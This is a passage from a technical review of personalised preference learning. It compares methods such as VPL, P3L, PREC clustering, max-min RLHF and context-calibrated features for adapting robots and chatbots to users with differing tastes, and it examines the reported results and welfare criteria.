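The formula starts with equal weights on all basis rewards, so it doesn't favour common tastes over rare ones. It also averages over the answers, whereas Bayes' rule adds up their log-probabilities. If the set contained only the careful and hurried rewards, a hurried user at β = 10 would get about 88% of the weight on "hurried" and 12% on "careful", however many questions they answered. This blend suits people with mixed tastes but dilutes a clear preference.

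Kalra and colleagues compared P3L with VPL and a single reward function on simulated tasks in which each user cared about one objective. They tested P3L both with and without information about which answers came from the same person.

| Task and measure | Single reward | VPL | P3L, answers linked to people | P3L, anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, accuracy | 70% | 67% | 85% | 79% |
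| Arm reaching, accuracy | 55% | 52% | 93% | 94% |
| Humanoid, accuracy | 76% | 75% | 88% | 78% |
| Kitchen with 2 tasks, accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Kitchen with 4 tasks, accuracy | 55% | 52% | 78% | 72% |
| Kitchen with 2 tasks, policy success | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Kitchen with 4 tasks, policy success | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

Accuracy here is the share of a new user's other answers predicted correctly, and 50% is chance. High accuracy does not guarantee that the robot will do what the user wants. In the last row, P3L used anonymous answers and predicted 72% of preferences correctly in the hardest kitchen, but its policies did what the user wanted only 5% of the time. Linking answers to the people who gave them affected the robot's behaviour much more than its predictions.

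VPL's poor results here contrast with those in its original paper. Kalra and colleagues observed posterior collapse in large state spaces and long tasks, and they compared whole trajectories, while the original maze experiment compared single states. They also ran the competing method themselves, so its scores may partly reflect their choice of settings. Another difference is that their version of VPL needs a fixed number of answers and has to be retrained if that number changes, while P3L accepts any number. (VPL's language-model version can also take varying numbers.)

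Language-model researchers use the same idea more widely. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe, a 2025 method that models user u's reward for a response as eᵀVw_u. The numbers in e describe the response, the matrix V holds the shared basis rewards, and only the weights w_u differ between users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates these weights from comparisons whose outcomes are still uncertain. In its human evaluation, some participants preferred the personalised responses almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Personalisation may therefore be worth the questions for only some users.

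More recent versions also track uncertainty in the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a probability distribution over the weights of known reward functions, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines basis rewards with variational inference. A robot with this information could stop asking questions once the remaining uncertainty no longer affected which path it took.

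### A few types of user, learned from rankings

If users fall into a few distinct groups, the company can learn one reward function per group. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) model a crowd as a mixture of M linear reward functions. The method learns each function's weights and share of the answers without knowing who gave which answer.

Pairwise comparisons from unidentified people can't always reveal the groups, as the earlier example with paths A, B and C showed, so Myers and colleagues ask for rankings. They assume that a person ranks K trajectories by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, with the Boltzmann model giving the probability of each choice. With unlimited rankings, this is enough to identify almost any mixture as long as

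M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets round down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two groups, rankings of eight for six groups, and rankings of ten for 24 groups.

In one of their studies, 26 people watched videos of a real robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but had no room, the top one was for cooked meals, and the bottom one was for toys. The participants worked in pairs, and the algorithm learned two reward functions from 15 rankings of six videos, without knowing which of the two people had given each ranking. Fifteen is a modest number of questions, but each ranking requires five successive choices, or 75 in all.

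Those answers teach the robot about a population, but it still has to find out which group a new person belongs to. It can use the groups' shares as its starting belief and apply Bayes' rule to the new person's answers. Of these methods, this is the closest to the cup example. Myers and colleagues did not measure how many answers the robot needs to identify a new person's group. They also had to fix the number of groups in advance, although a designer could try several values and compare how well they fit.

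### A reward network that adapts quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, adapt an entire reward network to each new task, but start from weights that make this easy. Their technique is a form of meta-learning. If ψ stands for the starting weights, one adaptation step gives

ψ′ = ψ − α·∇L(ψ, answers),

where L is the prediction error on the new answers and α is the step size. During pre-training, the program adjusts ψ so that the error *after* this step is low on every earlier task. When new answers arrive, the robot returns to ψ and adapts again to all the answers so far. Continuing from its latest weights worked less well.

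This method solved almost all of six new manipulation tasks with 200 to 2,500 simulated answers each, one twentieth of the number PEBBLE had used. Hejna and Sadigh then trained robots in simulation with 36 to 100 answers from a person, which took 22 minutes to an hour, including the robot's learning time. One expert answered the questions for most of these tests. Three more people took part in a reaching task, where performance began to drop once fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the assigned goal.

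These experiments varied the task rather than the user. Each person had a goal to teach, and any answer that contradicted it counted as a mistake. The same algorithm could treat each earlier user as a "task", but adapting thousands of network weights would probably take more answers than fitting a few basis weights. The algorithm's advantage is that the new reward doesn't have to be a combination of a few old ones. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also adapts to new tasks from comparisons, and chooses questions in a way that tolerates wrong answers.

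| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted to each user | Answers from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Encoder, reward network and policy | Latent variable of 8–32 numbers | 2–16 (simulated robots and users) |
| Basis rewards | A few reward directions | One weight per direction | 30 for users with an unfamiliar goal (simulated) |
| Mixture | One reward function per group, and each group's share | Probability of belonging to each group | Not measured |
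| Meta-learning | Starting weights of the reward network | All the network's weights | 36–100 from people, for a new task rather than a new taste |

### Unusual users pay more

A starting belief that helps most people makes the robot slower to learn the preferences of everyone else. This is a version of the cold-start problem, in which a system has to serve a user it has no data on. If 80% of earlier users were careful and a hurried user answers "B" at β = 10, the robot still assigns a 31% probability to the user being careful. A second, independent "B" reduces this to 5%. If the robot had started at 50%, the first "B" would have reduced the probability to 10% and the second to about 1%. The 80% starting belief therefore delays the robot by about one answer.

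Hurried users who answer noisily need many more answers to overcome the robot's initial bias towards "careful". At β = 1, the first "B" leaves the robot 76% sure that the user is careful, and even five in a row leave it 53% sure. A robot that asks only five questions about these two paths will treat every hurried user as careful. With six questions, it would recognise only the roughly 4% of hurried users who say "B" every time. On average, a hurried user needs about 41 answers just to cancel the initial bias.

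Researchers who report only average accuracy would conclude that the population data helped, even though it made the robot less accurate for hurried users. After one answer at β = 1, a robot that uses the population data is right about 80% of its users, including all the careful ones and none of the hurried ones. If it started at 50–50 instead, it would be right about only 56% of users overall, but about 58% of the hurried ones.

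A designer can soften the effect by starting between the true shares and 50–50. At β = 10, this barely hurts the majority, since one "A" makes the robot 95% sure of a careful user even from a 50–50 start. At β = 1, the designer faces a trade-off, because a robot that asks few questions can't serve both groups well.

### Users unlike anyone before

Some people want something that no earlier user wanted. For example, someone who dislikes both detours and fast-moving robots, with weights of (−0.3, −0.7), prefers the slow path close to the laptop (path C, with features 0.3 and 0.2), then A, then B. When the robot asks about A and B, this user says "A", and the robot becomes 99% sure that they are careful. If it then asks about A and C twice and the user says "C" both times, the robot will decide that they are slightly more likely to be hurried than careful and take path B, the one they like least.

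The robot made this mistake because it assumed everyone was either careful or hurried. Even a hurried user would say "C" twice in a row only 2% of the time, which should have been a warning. The robot could instead reserve 5% of its starting belief for "none of the above", a type whose answers are unpredictable. After the same three answers, it would be 95% sure that this user didn't fit either type, and could start learning their weights from scratch. If a careful user answered as expected, that 5% would fall to about 1%, so the precaution would do little harm.

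To test unfamiliar users, Kalra and colleagues left some simulated users out of training and then asked them 30 questions. On the arm-reaching task, P3L predicted 100% of their other answers when it had linked the training answers to people, and 94% when it hadn't. The figures for highway driving were 81% and 78%. VPL averaged about 42% on both tasks, which is worse than guessing, though its results varied greatly between runs.

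These results are encouraging, but some goals in the reaching task were direct opposites, such as left and right. P3L keeps both ends of each direction, so a user who wants the opposite of a familiar goal is not an entirely new case. A user who cares about noise would be harder to serve if no earlier user's choices had depended on it, because the learned description of a trajectory might not include noise. Hejna and Sadigh similarly expect a reward function trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one when a new task is very different from the old ones.

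### What the population data cost

These methods move much of the work from new users to earlier ones. VPL's training used 5,000 sets of answers for the maze and 10,000 for the box task. If each of the 10,000 sets had eight answers, that would be 80,000 answers, or about 89 hours at four seconds each. If the data then cut each new user's calibration from 100 questions to 10, the company would have asked fewer questions in total than it would have without the data after about 900 new users, provided the task stayed the same.

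For their manipulation tasks, Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on 250 reward functions with 6,000 answers each, or 1.5 million answers in total. People would need almost 1,700 hours to give that many. A program could generate the answers instead because the researchers had written a reward function for every earlier task. No such function is available for real people's tastes, so a designer who simulates users has to guess how tastes vary, even though the population data is meant to provide that information.

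In 2024, Poddar and colleagues named the lack of large, realistic data sets from diverse users as a key limitation, and Kalra and colleagues still relied on simulated users in 2026. Collecting such data also requires recording which answers came from the same person. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server.

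The number of people matters as well as the number of answers. If one user in a hundred has a particular taste, a company has to recruit about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who has it. Asking the first 50 people more questions would show their preferences more precisely, but there would still be a 61% chance that none of them had that taste.

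## How few policies can serve a varied population?

A company that knows how its users differ still has to decide how many policies to train. It could train one for everybody, one for each user, or a small set in which each policy serves people with similar tastes. In the cup example, a careful policy and a hurried one would suit everyone. Real tastes vary more gradually, so a small set will match most users' preferences only roughly.

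### Why a company might want few

One reason to share policies between users is that each user provides little data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users who give as few as 50 labels each. A personal policy has to be learned from those 50 labels, while five equal groups would have 300 labels each. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a group's estimate would be about 2.4 times as precise as an individual's. However, it would reflect the group's average taste rather than each member's own.

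The other reason is the effort of checking that each policy is safe. Kim and colleagues' example is the powered exoskeleton, a motorised brace that helps people with weak or paralysed legs to walk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) makes these exoskeletons class II prescription devices, which must meet special requirements. Manufacturers have to verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, test the device clinically in the environments where people will use it, and notify the agency before selling it. The first classification, for an exoskeleton called ReWalk, took a year from request to decision.

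The rule doesn't mention learned policies or explicitly require a manufacturer to repeat the clinical tests for each one. It allows for devices with several programs, since it requires the instructions to explain all of them. It is therefore only an inference, though a plausible one, that a thousand personal policies would be much harder to validate than three. A personal policy doesn't exist until its user has supplied some labels, so a company can't test it before selling the device, as it could with a small fixed set.

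A single policy that takes the user's preferences as an input, as in variational preference learning, doesn't avoid this problem. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a language model this way by writing the desired trade-off into the prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Only one policy has to be stored, but a tester would still have to check how it behaves across its whole range of inputs.

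### How much a handful can achieve

Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, isolated the problem of choosing a small set of policies by assuming that the company already knows every user's reward function. In their simplest test, 25 users each wanted a character to fetch something from a different square of a 5-by-5 grid. A policy scored 100 minus the number of steps in its round trip. With a policy for every user, the average score was 93.6. A single route through all 25 squares takes at least 26 steps, so it scores at most 74 for every user. The average was above 85 with three policies and above 90 with ten, so three policies achieved more than half of the possible gain over the single route.

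Their other tests, on four simulated walking and running robots, were stricter. Each user wanted a particular speed, and the user's score fell to zero once the robot was off by more than a twentieth of the speed range. Under that rule, one policy can score at most 5 out of 100 on average, ten can score 50, and fifty can score 90. The number of policies a company needs therefore depends heavily on how quickly users become dissatisfied as a robot departs from their ideal.

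The number of policies needed also depends on how many ways people differ. If ideal speeds are spread evenly along a scale, the average mismatch between a user's ideal speed and the nearest policy is 25% of the scale with one policy, 8% with three and 5% with five. Halving the average mismatch takes twice as many policies when people differ in one respect, about four times as many when they differ in two, and about 32 times as many when they differ in five.

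### How PREC groups users

Kim and colleagues' method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), has to learn the users' preferences as well as the groups. Users watch short segments of robot motion and label each one good or bad. PREC then works as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, learns to describe the robot's motion without using any labels. It takes the robot's state and action and predicts how the state will change at the next step. The program then fixes the encoder, so wrong labels can't distort it.
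2. The designer chooses the number of groups, K. Each group gets its own small reward network, which computes a reward from the encoder's description.
3. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward network best explains all of that user's labels.
4. It retrains each group's reward network, mostly on the labels of the group's current members.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 eight times, it trains one policy for each group from recorded motions, using that group's reward.

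In step 3, the probability that a user calls a segment good is 1/(1 + exp(−R)), where R is the segment's average predicted reward. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1 for a choice between the segment and an imaginary alternative that scores zero. The product of the probabilities of all the user's labels and the group's prior probability measures how well the group fits that user.

Alternating between steps 3 and 4 is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit groups that nobody has labelled. As with variational preference learning, assigning a user to one of a few types takes far fewer labels than learning a reward function. If two groups disagree about ten of a user's segments, the majority of those labels identifies the right group 92% of the time, even when 28% of labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues prove that the alternation never makes their objective worse, but it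 can still settle on a poor grouping if the first reward networks are misleading.

In step 4, the reward network for a very small group could memorise its few labels, including the mistaken ones. PREC therefore also trains each network on labels from users outside its group, with a weight of 0.05 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues call this weight the leak.

The leak affects small groups most, as intended, but it also shifts their reward functions towards the tastes of people outside the group. With 30 users, a group of ten gets about 9% of its training weight from outsiders, a group of two gets 41%, and a user alone in a group gets 59%. The share depends on the group's proportion of the population, so a group of 20 among 1,000 users would get 71% from outsiders, even though 20 people can supply plenty of labels. A company with many users should probably use a smaller leak.

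Before PREC, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used expectation–maximisation to group users and learn each group's reward at the same time for chatbots, although Kim and colleagues believe this approach is new. PREC's more distinctive parts are the leak, the label-free encoder and the application to robots.

### Thirty simulated users

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots: a cheetah, a four-legged "ant", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each of 30 simulated users gave their own weights to three features, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait, and called a segment good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

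Kim and colleagues tested whether PREC groups people with similar tastes by giving it 50 labels per user and computing a silhouette score from the users' true weights. The score is near 1 if users are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, near 0 if they are on the border between two groups, and negative if they are closer to another group. The table shows average scores across the four robots.

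| Number of groups | PREC | Best other method | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

With two groups, PREC is hardly better than ordinary clustering, and on the walker it is slightly worse (0.625 against 0.643). With five groups it is clearly better, even though the best other methods had the three true features and PREC did not. Those methods estimate each user's taste separately from only 50 labels and then group the estimates, so they work well only if the estimates are good.

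Real users also differ in strictness, and good/bad labels mix strictness with taste. In the cup example, the careful user scores paths A and B at 0.69 and 0.48, and the hurried user scores them at 0.41 and 0.72. They give opposite labels if the threshold for "good" is 0.5, but at 0.4 both users label both paths good, so the labels can't distinguish the two users. The tests avoid this problem because every simulated user had the same threshold.

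### Average, worst-off and Nash welfare

A well-separated group doesn't guarantee that its members like their policy. To judge a set of policies, a designer has to combine the scores of all users into one number, and there are several reasonable ways to do so. *Average welfare* is the mean score. *Worst-off welfare* is the lowest score. *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean, which for three users is the cube root of the product of their scores. Suppose two hurried users and a careful one have to share a single policy:

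| Policy | Hurried user 1 | Hurried user 2 | Careful user | Average | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.67** | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | **0.58** |
| Slow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.50 |

Each criterion picks a different policy. The average favours the fast policy because two large gains outweigh one large loss. Nash welfare penalises low scores more heavily and picks the compromise. It also has the practical advantage that users' scores don't need a common scale, because doubling one user's scores under every policy doesn't change the ranking. The scores do need a meaningful zero.

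If the company can deploy two policies, it can give the hurried users the fast one and the careful user the slow one. Average welfare is then 0.80, the worst-off user scores 0.60, and Nash welfare is 0.79. This is better than using any one policy for everyone on all three criteria.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat the three criteria as members of one family,

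((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p),

where x₁ to x_N are the users' scores. The average has p = 1, Nash welfare is the limit as p approaches 0, and worst-off welfare is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. For any given set of positive scores, the value never falls as p rises, so Nash welfare can't exceed the average. Their own method builds a small set of policies for a different purpose, which is to give a decision-maker options. In a public-health example, they used three policies, at least one of which reached 60% of the best achievable value for every p from minus infinity to 1.

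### PREC against shared and personal policies

For the welfare tests, each simulated user gave 50 labels per robot for the hopper and the walker, and 100 per robot for the other two. Kim and colleagues ran the tests with clean labels and with 16% or 28% of the labels altered by adapted versions of the five B-Pref failings. They compared PREC with a pooled reward function, a separate reward function for each user, variational preference learning, a method that learns a list of numbers for each user's identity, and RLDHP, Xue and colleagues' method for stabilising a shared reward network.

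With clean labels, PREC with three or five groups did best on all four robots by all three criteria, and this mostly remained true with altered labels. Kim and colleagues argue that the other methods did worse because the personal ones had too few labels to identify each user and the pooled ones had to fit conflicting preferences. That fits the arithmetic above, but they had to adapt the competing methods to good/bad labels themselves. They also chose a failing at random for each label, so no simulated user was consistently careless or biased. A real group might contain one member who is right 95% of the time and another who mostly guesses.

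PREC forms groups by how well they explain the labels, so it doesn't directly maximise any of the three criteria. Kim and colleagues also define the worst-off as the bottom 30% of users (nine people) instead of the single lowest-scoring user. If eight of those nine score 0.6 and the other scores 0, their average is still 0.53.

The advantage over personal policies depends on the number of labels per user, which Kim and colleagues varied from 10 to 500 in an appendix, on the hopper only. They report that PREC substantially outperformed both pooled and personal policies with 10 to 50 labels. But they also say that pooling was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when labels were few, so the first claim can't hold for every criterion. With 500 labels, personal policies had the highest average and Nash welfare. Giving 500 labels would take 33 minutes at four seconds each, which a person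 might accept for a device they will wear every day. It would take about six hours at the 44 seconds per comparison that participants with paralysis needed in the study described earlier.

This table shows some results from the ablation study, which removes parts of PREC to see what they contribute. The scores are averages over versions with two, three and five groups.

| Version | Cheetah, average | Ant, average | Ant, Nash | Hopper, average | Walker, average |
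|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.786 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.680 | 0.482 |
| Leak only | 0.784 | 0.417 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.512 |
| Label-free encoder only | 0.790 | 0.436 | 0.390 | 0.747 | 0.551 |
| Both parts | 0.798 | 0.468 | 0.427 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

The full method has the best score for every robot and criterion. Removing both the leak and the label-free encoder gives the weakest version in only 5 of the 12 combinations, although Kim and colleagues describe it as the weakest overall. In the other seven, the version with the leak but without the encoder is weakest. Adding the leak raises every score when the encoder is present. Without the encoder, the leak helps on the walker and slightly raises the ant's average, but it lowers the scores for the cheetah and the hopper. Removing the encoder lowers average welfare more than removing the leak does on all four robots.

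One entry must also be wrong. For the ant without either part, Nash welfare is 0.421 and average welfare is 0.413, but Nash welfare is a geometric mean and can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same scores. Averaging over several runs can't explain the discrepancy, since the same limit applies in each run. The error doesn't affect the comparison of average welfare between the full method and the others, but it makes the Nash results for the ant hard to trust.

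None of these tests involved people or physical robots. They also didn't include new users, because PREC formed its groups from the same 30 simulated users whose welfare Kim and colleagues then measured. A newcomer could label some segments and join the group that best fits those labels, as in step 3, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues measured how many labels that would take.

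### Training for the worst-off

A company that can deploy only one policy can train it to help the group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues do this for chatbots with *max–min* training, which aims to make the lowest group score as high as possible. At each step, the program computes every group's score and adjusts the policy to raise the lowest one. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

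The case for this approach is that how well a group is served no longer depends on its size. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward function on two equal groups of simulated annotators, it predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that fell to 42%, worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this kind of unfairness comes from the training objective, so fixes made after deployment don't remove the cause.

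On the same preferences, the max–min chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's standards and 60% of those judged by the second's. A chatbot trained with one reward function won 56% and 52% when the groups were equal in size, and 55% and 45% when the ratio was ten to one. The language model GPT-4 stood in for both the annotators and the judges, so these results provide little evidence about real people, but they suggest that protecting the worse-off group need not harm the other group much.

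However, max–min training can greatly lower most users' scores if one group is hard to please. Suppose 99 users score the fast policy at 0.80 and the slow one at 0.30, while one user scores them at 0.20 and 0.25. Max–min training chooses the slow policy, which lowers the score for each of the 99 users by 0.50 and raises it for the other user by 0.05.

A user who answers at random can have the same effect. The reward function learned from their labels may give every policy a similarly low score, in which case this user remains the worst-off whatever the robot does. The program then keeps adjusting the policy to fit noise and never optimizes it for anyone else. Users would also have a reason to exaggerate, since calling everything bad would increase their influence. *MPO* (2025) also lists unstable training and the resources needed to fit several reward models as practical drawbacks.

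Applying max–min to groups instead of individuals reduces the influence of any one noisy user, as long as that user isn't alone in a group. Another remedy is to compare each user's score with the best score any policy could give them. In the example with 100 users, the fast policy leaves the unusual user 0.05 short of their best, while the slow policy leaves everyone else 0.50 short. Minimising the largest shortfall therefore selects the fast policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses shortfall, which it calls regret, because the worst-case score is "not always the right benchmark". However, it addresses uncertainty about one reward function, not differences between users.

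Worst-case training can also be combined with a policy that takes the user's preferences as an input. Lee and colleagues continually shift training towards the trade-offs their language model currently handles worst. This helped most on trade-offs that a fixed mix of training examples had neglected. Because the model can respond differently to each stated preference, it can help one user without giving everyone else the same behaviour.

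A second policy would also resolve the conflict between the 99 users and the unusual one, since each could have the policy they prefer. But the company would have to validate a whole policy to raise one person's score from 0.20 to 0.25. That adds 0.0005 to welfare under the average criterion, which would hardly ever be worth the expense, but it is the only improvement that counts under the worst-off criterion.

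## How can a robot learn preferences that change with the situation?

Methods that sort users into groups assume that each person's preferences stay the same. The user described earlier, who wants path A with a full cup and path B with an empty one, fits neither the careful group nor the hurried one. To serve this person well, a robot has to find out why their answers change.

### Three causes of the same inconsistency

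Suppose a user compares paths A and B on many days and picks each about half the time. Plain error could explain this, but so could any of three other causes.

The situation may change how much a feature matters. An empty cup can't spill, so its distance from the laptop is irrelevant, even though the user is as careful as ever.

The user's priorities may change instead. On weekday mornings they are late for work and want the coffee quickly, even if the cup is full and might spill. On Sundays they would rather wait longer than risk coffee on their laptop.

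Or the robot may lack the feature that explains the change. Perhaps the user's phone sometimes lies under path A, and they don't want hot coffee carried over it. If the robot measures only speed and clearance from the laptop, its measurements of each path are the same whether or not the phone is there.

Each cause calls for a different response. The robot can learn once how an empty cup affects clearance and reuse that in every task with a cup. When the user's priorities change, the robot needs new weights, which it can learn from only a few answers but may have to relearn every morning. If the robot lacks a feature, such as one for phones, no choice of weights will explain the user's answers, and someone has to teach it that feature.

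From comparisons of these two paths alone, the robot can't tell whether the user's preference changed because the cup is empty or because their priorities changed. The score depends only on the weight multiplied by the feature, so making clearance irrelevant has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The difference appears in other tasks. A user in a hurry might also accept a path closer to the hot stove, but the stove is just as dangerous when the cup is empty.

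There is some evidence that real users' preferences depend on the situation. *WAFFLE* (2025) compared ways for a feeding robot to time its bites. A method that used wearable sensors got 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company. The researchers think the share fell because the methods were harder to compare during a conversation, so tastes may not have changed much. A clearer example is the method that waited for an open mouth, which people disliked most in company because it interrupted their talking.

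### How calibrated features work

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, address situations that change how much a feature matters. They replace each ordinary feature with a *calibrated feature*, which is the same feature adjusted for context. ("Calibrated" has nothing to do with a user's noise here.) They write it as

φ′(φ(s), s),

where s is the state, meaning everything the robot records about one moment, φ(s) is the ordinary feature, and φ′ is its adjusted value. Both values lie between 0 and 1.

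In the cup example, φ′ could leave the clearance as it is when the cup is full and set it to 1 for every path when the cup is empty. The careful user's weights stay at (0.7, 0.3) throughout:

| Cup | Score of A | Score of B | Picks A at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.69 | 0.48 | 89% |
| Empty | 0.76 | 0.97 | 11% |

The robot learns φ′ and the weights separately:

1. It shows the user two states and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. An empty mug near the laptop beats a full mug in the same place. The user can also answer that the states are equal, for example if the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both.
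2. A small neural network learns φ′ from these answers. Nobody tells it which parts of the state are context, so it has to work out for itself that cup fullness affects laptop distance and that the stove's position doesn't.
3. The program fixes φ′. The user then answers ordinary comparisons about which state they prefer overall, and the program fits a weight to each calibrated feature.

In step 2, the probability P of each answer follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the calibrated feature in place of the reward. The network minimises

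L = (λ·ℓ(equal answers) + ℓ(other answers)) / number of answers,

where ℓ adds up −ln P over the answers. As in Christiano and colleagues' study, an "equal" counts as half a vote for each state, so it pulls the two values of φ′ together. These answers therefore teach the network when a feature stops mattering, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give them ten times the weight of the others (λ = 10). A further small penalty discourages large outputs.

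When the robot asks about one feature at a time, the user's other preferences don't affect the answer. In an ordinary comparison of a full cup and an empty one, the user might choose the faster path, and the robot would learn little about their preferences around laptops. However, people must be able to understand each feature and judge it on its own. If the user is in a hurry the next day, the robot only has to repeat step 3, because the effect of an empty cup on clearance hasn't changed.

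### Against multi-task learning

The usual alternative is *multi-task reward learning*. One network learns a compact description of the state from many tasks, and each task has its own small reward function that uses this description. If cup fullness matters in many of the tasks, the description should include it. Nobody has to ask about fullness directly, but the network needs enough data from enough tasks to learn that it matters.

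Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated arm that carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness, or a utensil of varying sharpness past a stove of varying heat. Context affected one of each setting's three features in some tests and all three in others. The multi-task networks trained on 10, 25 or 50 reward functions, and another version trained on only one. The table shows how often each method predicted a simulated user's choice between two new states, after 5 or 10 ordinary comparisons on a new task. The rows for one feature are averages over the three features.

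| Setting | Features that context affects | Calibrated, 5 answers | Best multi-task, 5 answers | Calibrated, 10 answers | Best multi-task, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One | 80% | 66% | 84% | 70% |
| Block | All three | 81% | 74% | 85% | 77% |
| Cup | One | 77% | 67% | 83% | 70% |
| Cup | All three | 81% | 71% | 82% | 73% |
| Utensil | One | 83% | 72% | 85% | 77% |
| Utensil | All three | 79% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

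The largest gain was 14.9 percentage points, given as "up to 15%" in the paper's summary. According to the summary, calibrated features also reached the same accuracy as the multi-task methods with a tenth as many preference comparisons.

Those counts exclude the questions about single features that the robot had already asked, which numbered 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The multi-task methods got the same number of preliminary answers, so the comparison between methods is fair in that respect. But a new user who has to teach all three features would answer 305 questions before the robot reached the accuracy shown for five. If calibrated features then reduce each new task from 100 comparisons to 10, the user will have answered fewer questions in total, including the initial 300, from the fourth task onwards.

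The tests also favoured calibrated features in other ways. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. When context affected one feature, the method did not have to identify it. The 100 answers were spread over 50 tasks, and two per task is hardly enough to learn from. A company with thousands of answers from earlier users might see a much smaller advantage from calibrated features.

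The simulated users were also reliable. They answered at β = 20, so they chose correctly 88% of the time even when the two values differed by only 0.1. The method assumed β = 1, but underestimating β usually does little harm. These results are therefore much better evidence of how the method handles context than of how it handles noise.

The robot didn't properly learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. Stove heat varied continuously, so random questions almost never showed a stove that was completely off. Asking more questions about situations the robot has been taught poorly would help.

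### Twelve people and a set of utensils

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to teach two calibrated features: how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. After 50 practice questions, each participant answered 100 questions per feature, and each set of 100 took roughly 8 to 10 minutes. Whole sessions lasted 70 to 90 minutes.

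Participants then judged four unlabelled versions of each feature. Ratings could range from 4 to 28, and a rank of 1 was best.

| Questions used for training | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

All calibrated versions did significantly better than the ordinary feature, and those calibrated with 50 questions did better than those with 25. Ratings barely rose between 50 and 100 questions, so four or five minutes of questions per feature may be enough.

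This is good evidence that people can answer the unusual questions, but weaker evidence that they would like the resulting robot, because participants rated a coloured 3D map of good and bad hand positions rather than a robot carrying a knife. Participants were also told which aspect of the situation to think about, and the study did not include learning a reward function on top.

### What a shared starting point could save

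Before answering, participants described what they wanted in a sentence or two. For distance from a person, six of the 12 gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther away. The other six described five variants, such as treating a spoon and a spatula alike. For the stove, seven wanted more distance as the heat rose, and the other five each wanted something different. One made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula.

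A company could therefore ship its robot with the general rule and let users correct it. Suppose it takes 10 questions to check whether a user follows the rule and 50 to teach a variant from scratch. If half of users follow the rule, the average falls from 50 questions per feature to 35. If starting from the general rule means a variant takes only 25 more questions to teach, the average falls to about 23. Nobody has tested either figure.

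The saving depends on how many people share the rule, which the study doesn't establish. Six out of 12 is compatible with a true share of about 21% to 79%, and at 20% the checking would cancel out the saving. A single reviewer also formed the groups from very short descriptions. Of two people who both wrote "the sharper, the farther", one may want a knife 30 centimetres away and the other a metre away.

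### Switching features on and off

An earlier approach treats relevance as yes-or-no. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that sees a neighbouring car brake. Usually the car should ignore this, since its neighbour may just be turning left. But at a pedestrian crossing, the braking may be the only sign that someone is stepping into the road.

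The method has two stages. First, people mark which features matter in a small part of the training data, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. Then a second model learns the task while the program scrambles or blanks out every feature that the first model predicts to be irrelevant, so that the second model can't rely on them.

They tested it on three problems:

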